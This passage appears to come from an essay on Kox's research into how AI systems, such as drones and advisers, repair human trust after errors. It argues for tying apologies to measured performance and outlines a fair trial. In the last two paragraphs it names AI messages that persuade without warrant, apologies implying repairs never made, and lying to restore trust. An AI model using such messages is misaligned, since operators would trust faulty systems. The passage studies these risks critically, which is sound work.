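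The experiments partly support this objection. Students thought a guide was more capable after hearing about a sensor that was still too weak, and civilians trusted a drone more after an apology that promised no repair. But some people trust a useful system too little after one error, and Kox presents these strategies as tools for that problem. Using them properly requires knowing that trust is too low, which a questionnaire alone cannot show.

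Designers could answer the objection by tying each message to measured performance. For example, a system might report that it had mislabelled a hovering helicopter, that it had made the same mistake in 12 of 40 tests, and that nobody had corrected the fault. After a correction, it might report no mistakes in 60 new tests. The first message should lower trust in that kind of label, and the second should raise it. Neither should much change trust in other labels.

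This reply is good as long as the measurements are honest and relevant. Operators usually cannot check the measurements. The West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested, even though its advice was no better than chance. An enemy can also create conditions the tests did not cover. Independent testers and a clear statement of the test conditions would help, but operators would still need to watch for new kinds of error.

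A fair trial of any repair message would use two systems that make the same visible error, and engineers would then correct only one. Participants would receive the message from both systems, then decide under a deadline whether to follow each one's advice. A good message would increase their use of the corrected system without increasing their use of the faulty one. A message that increased both equally would be persuading participants without helping them tell which system to rely on. Kox left denials out of her experiments because she believes that AI systems should not lie, even when lying would restore trust. By the same standard, a system's apology should not imply an improvement that nobody has made.
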